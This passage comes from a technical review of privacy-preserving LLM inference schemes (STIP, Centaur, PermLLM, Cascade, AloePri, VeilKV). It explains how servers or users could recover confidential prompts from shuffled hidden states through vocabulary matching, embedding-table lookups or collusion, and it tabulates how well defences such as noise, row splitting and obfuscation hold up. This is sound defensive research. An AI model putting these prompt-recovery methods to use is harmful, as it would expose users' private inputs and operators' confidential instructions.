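If the model uses the embedding table of an open-weight model, the server can sort the user's starting vectors and look them up in the sorted public table. This reveals the prompt before the first layer runs.

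The server's operator could also sign up as a user. In the original STIP, signing up would be enough to get the embedding table. In the published version, the operator could send known words, observe the vectors that arrive, and correct for the random scaling. Sending every token in Llama's vocabulary once would take 128,256 tokens. Luo and colleagues exclude such cases for Centaur by assuming that the cloud and the client do not collude, but an operator with its own user account would not need to collude with anyone.

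Thomas and colleagues tested only one part of this argument, the uniqueness of sorted embedding rows, which supports both the lookup in a public table and the matching step for the output layer. They did not run either workaround against STIP or Centaur, and their success rates are for an attacker who has the original weights and embedding table.

### A simpler route in Centaur

The Centaur cloud may need neither workaround, because Luo and colleagues' algorithms give it the shuffled embedding table. The user's token numbers select rows from this table in secret-shared form. At the next layer normalisation, the developer sends its share to the cloud, which then sees the selected rows, also shuffled by π.

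The cloud could therefore look up each revealed row in its own table and read off the token number, without sorting anything or running any candidates. BERT and GPT-2 also add a position vector to each row. The cloud would have to subtract these vectors, but they are the same for every prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested attacks on values inside the first transformer layer, but not at this earlier step. They call their test attacker "overly idealized" because it has full access to the developer's part of the model. However, the real cloud already holds nearly all of the weights in shuffled form.

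### Who could learn whose prompt in PermLLM?

Thomas and colleagues count PermLLM among the schemes they broke, although Zheng and colleagues designed it to give the shuffled values to the user rather than the model provider. The table shows what each party could learn from the steps of the protocol.

| Party | What it receives | Can it learn the user's prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt and the shuffled values | Already knows it |
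| Provider | Weights, shuffles and masked shares | Not if the masks hide the shares completely |
| Helper | Shuffles and random masks, before the run | No, because it receives no user data |
| Provider and helper together | The masks and the masked values | Yes, without any attack on the shuffle |

The provider and helper could learn the prompt by pooling what they know. The user sends the provider x₁ − r₀, and the helper knows r₀, so together they can recover x₁, add the provider's share x₀ and obtain the unshuffled values. They could also read the tokens directly, because each token enters the embedding step as a masked list of zeros with a single 1, and the helper knows the mask. PermLLM assumes that the helper does not collude with the provider, and the shuffle would not protect the prompt if it did.

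The provider does not learn the reply either. In the steps of Zheng and colleagues' token-selection algorithm, only the user decrypts the chosen token, although one line of the algorithm states that the provider ends up with it.

The masks that hide data from the provider may give less protection than they appear to. For speed, PermLLM shares ordinary decimal numbers and hides each one under noise about 100 times as large. Integer arithmetic would hide the numbers completely, and Zheng and colleagues say PermLLM can use it instead. Averaging 10,000 independent values would shrink the noise to about the size of the signal, and a model with 30 layers and 4,096 hidden dimensions gives the provider more than 120,000 noisy values per token. Since the provider has the weights, it might be able to use a noisy version of vocabulary matching, but neither group tested this.

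The user sees the shuffled values but receives very little of the model. Zheng and colleagues make public only the position embeddings and some normalisation weights, less than 0.01% of the parameters. A user who knows nothing else about the model cannot run candidates through it.

The attack would matter if the provider ran an open-weight model and added confidential instructions to the prompt. The user would then receive shuffled hidden states for those instructions and might be able to recover them from the states.

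### Models without a causal mask

The token-by-token search fails on BERT once attention has mixed the whole prompt into every row. But before the first attention step, each row depends only on its own token and position, so an attacker with the embedding table can test each position separately, even if the entries are shuffled. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so recovering a 50-token prompt takes about 1.5 million comparisons, without running the model.

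If the rows are shuffled too, the attacker can test every token at every position, which takes 50 times as many comparisons. The attacker could then work out the order from BERT's position vectors. Since STIP sends the starting vectors to the server and Centaur reveals them at the first layer normalisation, using an encoder such as BERT would not protect the prompt in either scheme from a server that knows the table.

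ChatGLM-6B, the model on which Zheng and colleagues demonstrated PermLLM, also lets the tokens of a prompt attend to later ones. It does not add position vectors before the first attention step, so an observer who saw the shuffled rows at that point could identify the tokens but not their order. In deeper layers, the observer would need another method, such as Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifiers, which they tested only on unshuffled states.

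### The right model, precision and layer

The threshold ε allows for small rounding differences between the attacker's copy and the victim's model, but a different version of the model may produce larger differences. If the victim's system rounds the weights to four bits, the attacker should round them the same way.

An attacker who can send prompts can check directly whether their copy of the model matches the target model. Yi and colleagues' program does this before decoding, by comparing the values it computes from the public model with those produced by its test prompt.

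Without that access, an attacker may be able to use the start token that many models place before every prompt. Running this token through the copy gives its hidden state after every layer. If one of these states matches an observed row, the attacker has probably found the right model and layer. A party that runs the model already knows the layer.

The attacker also needs the text from its beginning, because later rows depend on earlier text. Servers often store the results for a shared opening, such as an assistant's standard instructions, and process only what follows. An attacker who sees only those later rows has to know or guess the opening.

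### Private fine-tunes and closed models

A private fine-tune changes the hidden states, which can make a wrong token the closest match. Suppose fine-tuning changes the state of token a in the toy model from (0.90, −0.20, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.84, −0.10, 0.48, 0.08). After sorting, this state is 0.26 away from the original a but 0.20 away from c, so an attacker with the original model would choose c.

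The effect of fine-tuning on these attacks seems to vary widely. On unshuffled states, Qu and colleagues' attack still worked well against a fine-tuned Llama, while Dong and colleagues' attack did poorly against a medical version of Llama-3. Neither group used vocabulary matching with sorted distances, so these results do not show how well that method would work on shuffled states from an unknown fine-tune.

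Fine-tuning gives less protection against a STIP or Centaur server, which holds the fine-tuned weights in shuffled form. Some fine-tuning methods change only the attention weights, so the starting vectors remain those of the public model, and the server can use the public table to identify the tokens.

An ordinary customer of a fully closed model sees no hidden states and so cannot use these attacks. Someone who sees the states but lacks the model's weights would have to train an inversion model. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovered prompts from a model's output scores without using its weights, and it reached F1 scores of around 75. That attack used the output scores in their normal order, whereas STIP and PermLLM both shuffle them.

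A fixed shuffle may not stop such training if the attacker can send prompts. The training examples would then have the same shuffle as the victim's data, so the network could learn what each shuffled position means without knowing its original position. Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifiers might work on STIP's hidden states until the developer changes π. A separate shuffle for every row would prevent this.

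## Which countermeasures stop the attacks?

Adding a little random noise to shuffled hidden states stopped vocabulary matching in the one experiment that tested this defense, and the model worked as well as before. But the attack was built for states without noise, and nobody appears to have published a version adapted to noisy ones. Researchers have also proposed splitting the prompt among many machines, transforming the model's weights together with the text, and encrypting stored data.

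### Noise, random prefixes and rounding

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of making hidden states harder to match, all on Gemma-2-2B-IT. The first adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the starting vectors. The second places a random vector in front of the prompt, which attention mixes into every later row. The third rounds the model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4.

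For each change, they retuned the threshold ε and attacked 1,000 prompts. The table gives the ROUGE-L score of the recovered text, where 1 is perfect, at whichever of six layers the attack did best. The last column compares the changed model's score on LiveBench, a set of language, reasoning and mathematics tests, with the unchanged model's.

| Change | No shuffle | Rows shuffled | Entries shuffled | Factorized-2D | Model performance |
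|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random prefix | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

LiveBench scores vary between runs, so the figures above 100% do not mean that noise improved the model. Noise of 0.01 and the random prefix did not measurably lower the scores, while noise of 0.1 left the model almost useless. Rounding gave little protection, and an attacker can apply the same rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from unshuffled states of models with four-bit weights.

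Adding noise without shuffling the states did little to stop the attack. At σ = 0.1, the attack still recovered most of the text, although the model could no longer use the states. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found the same pattern on LLaMA-2-7B with airline reviews. Noise of 0.1 lowered an attack's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Noise of 0.5 lowered it to 31%, but raised the model's perplexity from 18 to about 2,958, which means its predictions became much worse.

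### Why does noise work better on shuffled states?

Sorting removes much of the difference between a wrong token and the right one. In the toy model with tokens a, b and c, suppose the user's token is b and noise changes its hidden state from (0.3, 0.5, −0.7, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.8, −0.3, 0.1).

| Token | Distance with entries in order | Distance after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.3 | **0.3** |
| b (correct) | **0.8** | 0.8 |
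| c | 2.2 | 0.4 |

With the entries in their original order, b is clearly the nearest to the observation, because the values of a and c are in the wrong positions. Sorting discards the positions, and a's sorted values are the closest.

The same thing happens in longer vectors. If two vectors each contain 2,304 independent draws from the same normal distribution (2,304 is the width of Gemma-2-2B), sorting both makes the typical distance between them about 30 times smaller. Sorting also shrinks the effect of the noise, but by much less. The values in a real hidden state are not independent random draws, so 30 is only a rough guide.

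Sorting cannot explain the result for shuffled rows, because the entries within each row stayed in order. Noise probably hides the small differences between hidden states of the same token at different positions, so the program picks the wrong row. That row is then missing when the program needs it later, and the program computes all further candidates from the wrong text. Without a shuffle, a mistake at one position does not change which row comes next. A random prefix could cause the same problem, because it changes every row in a way the attacker cannot calculate.

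ROUGE-L may also understate what the attacker learned, since it only counts words in the right order. Recovering all the words of a prompt with fifty different words, but in random order, would score about 0.21. An attack that found most of the words but lost their order could therefore produce the prefix scores of 0.17 to 0.19, but not the score of 0.07, which is too low.

### Could an attacker see through the noise?

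Thomas and colleagues adjusted the threshold for noise but did not redesign the attack, which still compared noisy states with noise-free candidates. They describe the low scores as necessary but not sufficient for security, and leave stronger attacks to future work.

They also suggest that noise of 0.01 might repair STIP and Centaur. This is doubtful, because a server that runs candidates through its shuffled copy of the model does not need to sort anything. This approach resembles the unshuffled case, where the attack still scored 0.93, although the server would have to label its vectors. The server could also average repeated vectors while the shuffle stays the same. If each copy has fresh noise, averaging 100 copies of a token's starting vector reduces the noise to a tenth. Nobody has tested either idea.

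The closest later work adapts trained inversion models, mostly to unshuffled states. Huang and colleagues removed noise before training, which helped against one noise-based defence, but only by a few percentage points. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports that training on noisy states at most doubled an inversion model's accuracy on Mistral-7B, from 1.1% of tokens to 2.2% in one case. That model had to reconstruct 32 tokens from a single hidden state, which is much harder than recovering one token from each row. In the same tests, a type of noise that was optimal according to a theorem protected the text worst. Most of that noise was in directions that an inversion model does not use.

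Knowing the defence can make a larger difference to an attacker. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) compressed each of GPT-2's hidden states from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compressor and searched for input vectors that reproduced its output still recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens on average, depending on the layer.

Another tested defence blends each hidden state with a secret one from an earlier batch. The attacker recovered at most 1.5% of documents without an error, but still recovered between 83% and 91% of the tokens, so the defence left most of the text exposed.

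### Cascade: giving each machine a few rows

Vocabulary matching needs a hidden state for nearly every position. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, proposes dividing the hidden states among several machines so that none has enough to search token by token. The scheme does not shuffle or encrypt the values in the hidden states.

Most of a layer processes each row separately, so each machine can handle its own rows. Attention is harder because it compares every query with every earlier key. Cascade gives this work to additional machines, each of which receives queries from one group of rows and keys and values from another. Along with its partial result, each attention machine returns the sum of the exponentials of its scores. If two machines return partial results of 10 and 20, with sums of 3 and 1, the combined result is (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 12.5, exactly what a single machine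 would have calculated. (The machines also return their largest scores, which keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer.)

Suppose three machines share a ten-token prompt. The first holds rows 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second rows 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third rows 5 and 6. The first machine can read its own four tokens from their starting vectors. To find tokens 3 to 6, it would have to try combinations of four tokens until one reproduced row 7 at a later layer. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10^21 combinations. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 136,000 years. Thomas and colleagues count token 7 as unknown too, which gives about 10^27 combinations.

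An attacker would try likely wordings first. The original attack used a language model to guide its guesses and needed about 100 candidates per token, so filling a four-token gap might take only around 100^4, or 100 million, runs. Larger gaps are much safer. If eight machines each hold groups of eight consecutive rows, 56 tokens separate one group from the next on the same machine, and even a guided search would take far too many runs.

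Thomas and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-IT to fill in the missing text from the first layer's hidden states. The table shows its ROUGE-L scores.

| Consecutive rows in each group | 4 machines | 8 machines | 12 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.191 |

Longer groups make the missing text harder to guess, but they also give each machine longer pieces of the prompt. Eight consecutive tokens can contain a name or a short password, so a secret that falls inside one group is exposed even if average scores are low.

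The attention machines are a further problem because each receives rows from two groups, so Cascade divides the groups again for attention. With groups of eight rows and eight main machines, dividing each machine's rows into four parts lowered the attention machines' score to 0.24, close to the main machines' 0.22. But this creates 32 parts, and therefore 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairings of queries with keys.

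Cascade is much faster than secure multi-party computation. The next table gives the time and network traffic for one run on a 128-token prompt over a wide-area network. Puma, like MPCFormer, is a cryptographic protocol.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | Traffic, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.09 s | 0.27 s | – |
| Cascade, 4 main machines | 0.59 s | 1.57 s | 0.101 GB |
| Cascade, 8 main machines | 0.74 s | 1.58 s | 0.203 GB |
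| Puma | 33.91 s | 73.72 s | 27.246 GB |
| MPCFormer | 55.32 s | 141.22 s | 32.577 GB |

These tests used 6 and 18 physical machines, fewer than the number of roles in the protocol. Some machines must therefore have taken several roles, so they could access more rows than one role allows.

This defense also depends on the machines' operators not pooling their rows. In the ten-token example, the first two machines together would lack only tokens 5 and 6, which leaves at most 66 billion combinations and far fewer likely ones. If all the operators cooperated, they could read the whole prompt from its starting vectors.

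In the published paper, Thomas and colleagues call Cascade secure against their own attack and earlier ones. They base this claim of statistical security on low reconstruction scores, not on a cryptographic proof. No later attack on Cascade appears to have been published.

### AloePri: transforming the text and the model together

AloePri hides the prompt behind a secret relabelling of tokens and changes the model's weights so that the server cannot work out the relabelling. Researchers at ByteDance and Nanjing University describe the design in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. The user starts with an ordinary copy of the model and prepares it in four steps:

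1. Relabel the vocabulary at random, and rearrange the embedding table and output layer to match.
2. Add random noise to both. The recommended noise in the embedding table is as large as the normal variation among its entries.
3. Multiply the weights by secret key matrices that cancel between layers, like the shuffle in STIP. But these matrices also mix the entries of each hidden state and add 256 more, so sorting no longer recovers the original values.
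4. Shuffle the attention heads, and some of the dimensions inside each head.

The server runs the altered model with its usual software on relabelled text, and the user translates the reply. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, took 19.6 milliseconds per token with AloePri and 19.1 without it.

Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the original model and the method. They tested the version of vocabulary matching that compares sorted weights. The table shows how many tokens and personal details this attack recovered from a set of private prompts, and how AloePri changed the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

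| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered | MMLU, original | MMLU, AloePri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.57% | 0% | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.80% | 1.12% | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 5.91% | 2.43% | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 10.10% | 2.63% | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 12.36% | 2.37% | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.64% | 1.23% | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.05% | 1.62% | 87.6 | 84.6 |

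The paper's main claim, that the attack recovers less than 5% of tokens, is for DeepSeek-V3.1. The same attack recovered a quarter of the tokens from Qwen3-14B, though few of them were personal details. Scores also fell more on some other tasks than on MMLU. For example, Qwen3-MoE-30B lost about 7 points on questions about everyday physics.

Much of the protection comes from the noise. On Qwen2.5-14B, vocabulary matching recovered 13.5% of tokens at one of the paper's standard settings, but more than 30% when Lin and colleagues halved the noise in the embedding table. With less noise, the altered matrices differ from the originals almost only in the order of their rows and columns, which sorting can undo.

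Lin and colleagues also added the protections one at a time and ran Dong and colleagues' inversion attack on the model's internal values.

| Protections | Tokens recovered from hidden states | Tokens recovered from attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40.0% | 87.14% |
| Noise and key matrices | 0.82% | 87.14% |
| Noise, key matrices and attention shuffles | 0% | 0% |

The key matrices cancel when the server multiplies queries by keys, which leaves the shuffles to protect the attention scores. An attacker might get around the shuffled order of the heads by comparing each head with all the others, much as vocabulary matching compares a candidate with every remaining row. The shuffle inside each head changes the scores slightly, which could make such an attack harder.

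The mathematical guarantee adds little to these experiments. It uses a form of differential privacy, in which a smaller budget ε means that changing the tokens has less effect on what the server sees. Lin and colleagues consider a user who first replaces some tokens at random with a budget of ε₁, and prove that AloePri lowers this budget by

ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂),

where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ depends on the noise in the weights. At the recommended noise level, ε₂ is at least π²n. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, a budget of 1 would therefore fall by less than two trillionths. If the user does not replace any tokens, the bound is at least 1.6 × 10^11, which is far too large to rule out recovery of the prompt.

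The evidence for AloePri comes almost entirely from its designers' tests, which included frequency analysis. No independent attack on AloePri appears to have been published. Lin and colleagues say they aim for adjustable protection against attackers with limited means, not security against every attacker.

### VeilKV: encrypting the stored cache

Yi and colleagues used repeated tokens to recover the secrets that KV-Cloak reuses, and designed VeilKV to replace it. VeilKV encrypts keys and values before storing them, and adds a code that reveals any later change. It ties each private part of the cache to its owner, the request and the current version of the encryption key. Users can still share the stored opening of a prompt if that opening is public.

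In tests, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 altered or mislabelled caches. When two models continued from restored caches in vLLM, they produced exactly the same tokens and scores as without encryption. The table compares the median speeds of VeilKV and KV-Cloak for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of 32 to 767 tokens.

| Operation | VeilKV | KV-Cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the cache | 103–555 ms | 32–33 ms |
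| Restore the cache | 37–494 ms | 50–52 ms |

VeilKV takes at least three times as long as KV-Cloak to protect a cache. It restores the cache faster for the shortest prompts, but takes up to about ten times as long for the longest. Most of the extra time comes from moving the cache to the CPU for encryption, whereas KV-Cloak runs entirely on the GPU. However, someone who copies a cache stored by VeilKV learns nothing from the values unless they can break the encryption or obtain the key.

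VeilKV does not protect the computation. The model needs the original keys and values, so the software decrypts them inside a part of the system that the user has to trust. An operator who can read the graphics processor's memory during a run could still use vocabulary matching. The current version is a prototype, and Yi and colleagues say a production system would also need hardware to protect the keys and stop an attacker from restoring old records.

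### How do these compare with cryptography and trusted hardware?

Secure multi-party computation gives the strongest guarantee. As long as the parties follow the protocol and do not pool their shares, none of them learns anything about the prompt beyond what the protocol is meant to reveal. But it is still extremely slow. Lin and colleagues cite about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B with BumbleBee, a protocol from 2023. The Cascade paper gives about five minutes to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-2-7B using Puma, another such protocol.

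Trusted hardware is much faster. Lin and colleagues report that PipeLLM, a 2025 system for graphics processors with built-in protection, reduces throughput by less than 20% on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. Its users have to trust the manufacturer and rely on the protected area being secure. Many data centres also have older processors without this protection, which is one reason Lin and colleagues chose obfuscation.

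Trusted hardware protects only the data that stays inside it, and some systems send large calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes how that processor's operator could recover prompts from the data it receives. The operator runs public text through a local copy of the model, records the values that would leave the trusted hardware, and trains a second language model to turn such values back into prompts.

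| Method | What keeps the prompt hidden | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation (BumbleBee) | Cryptography, if the parties do not collude | About 8 minutes per token, LLaMA-7B |
| Trusted hardware (PipeLLM) | The processor's protected area, if it has no exploitable flaw | Less than 20% lower throughput |
| Cascade | Gaps too long to guess, if the machines do not pool rows | 1.58 s instead of 0.27 s, BERT-large |
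| AloePri | Secret changes to tokens and weights, if no attack can undo them | 19.6 ms instead of 19.1 ms per token, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| VeilKV | Encryption, but only while the cache is in storage | 103–555 ms to protect a cache, Llama-3.1-8B |
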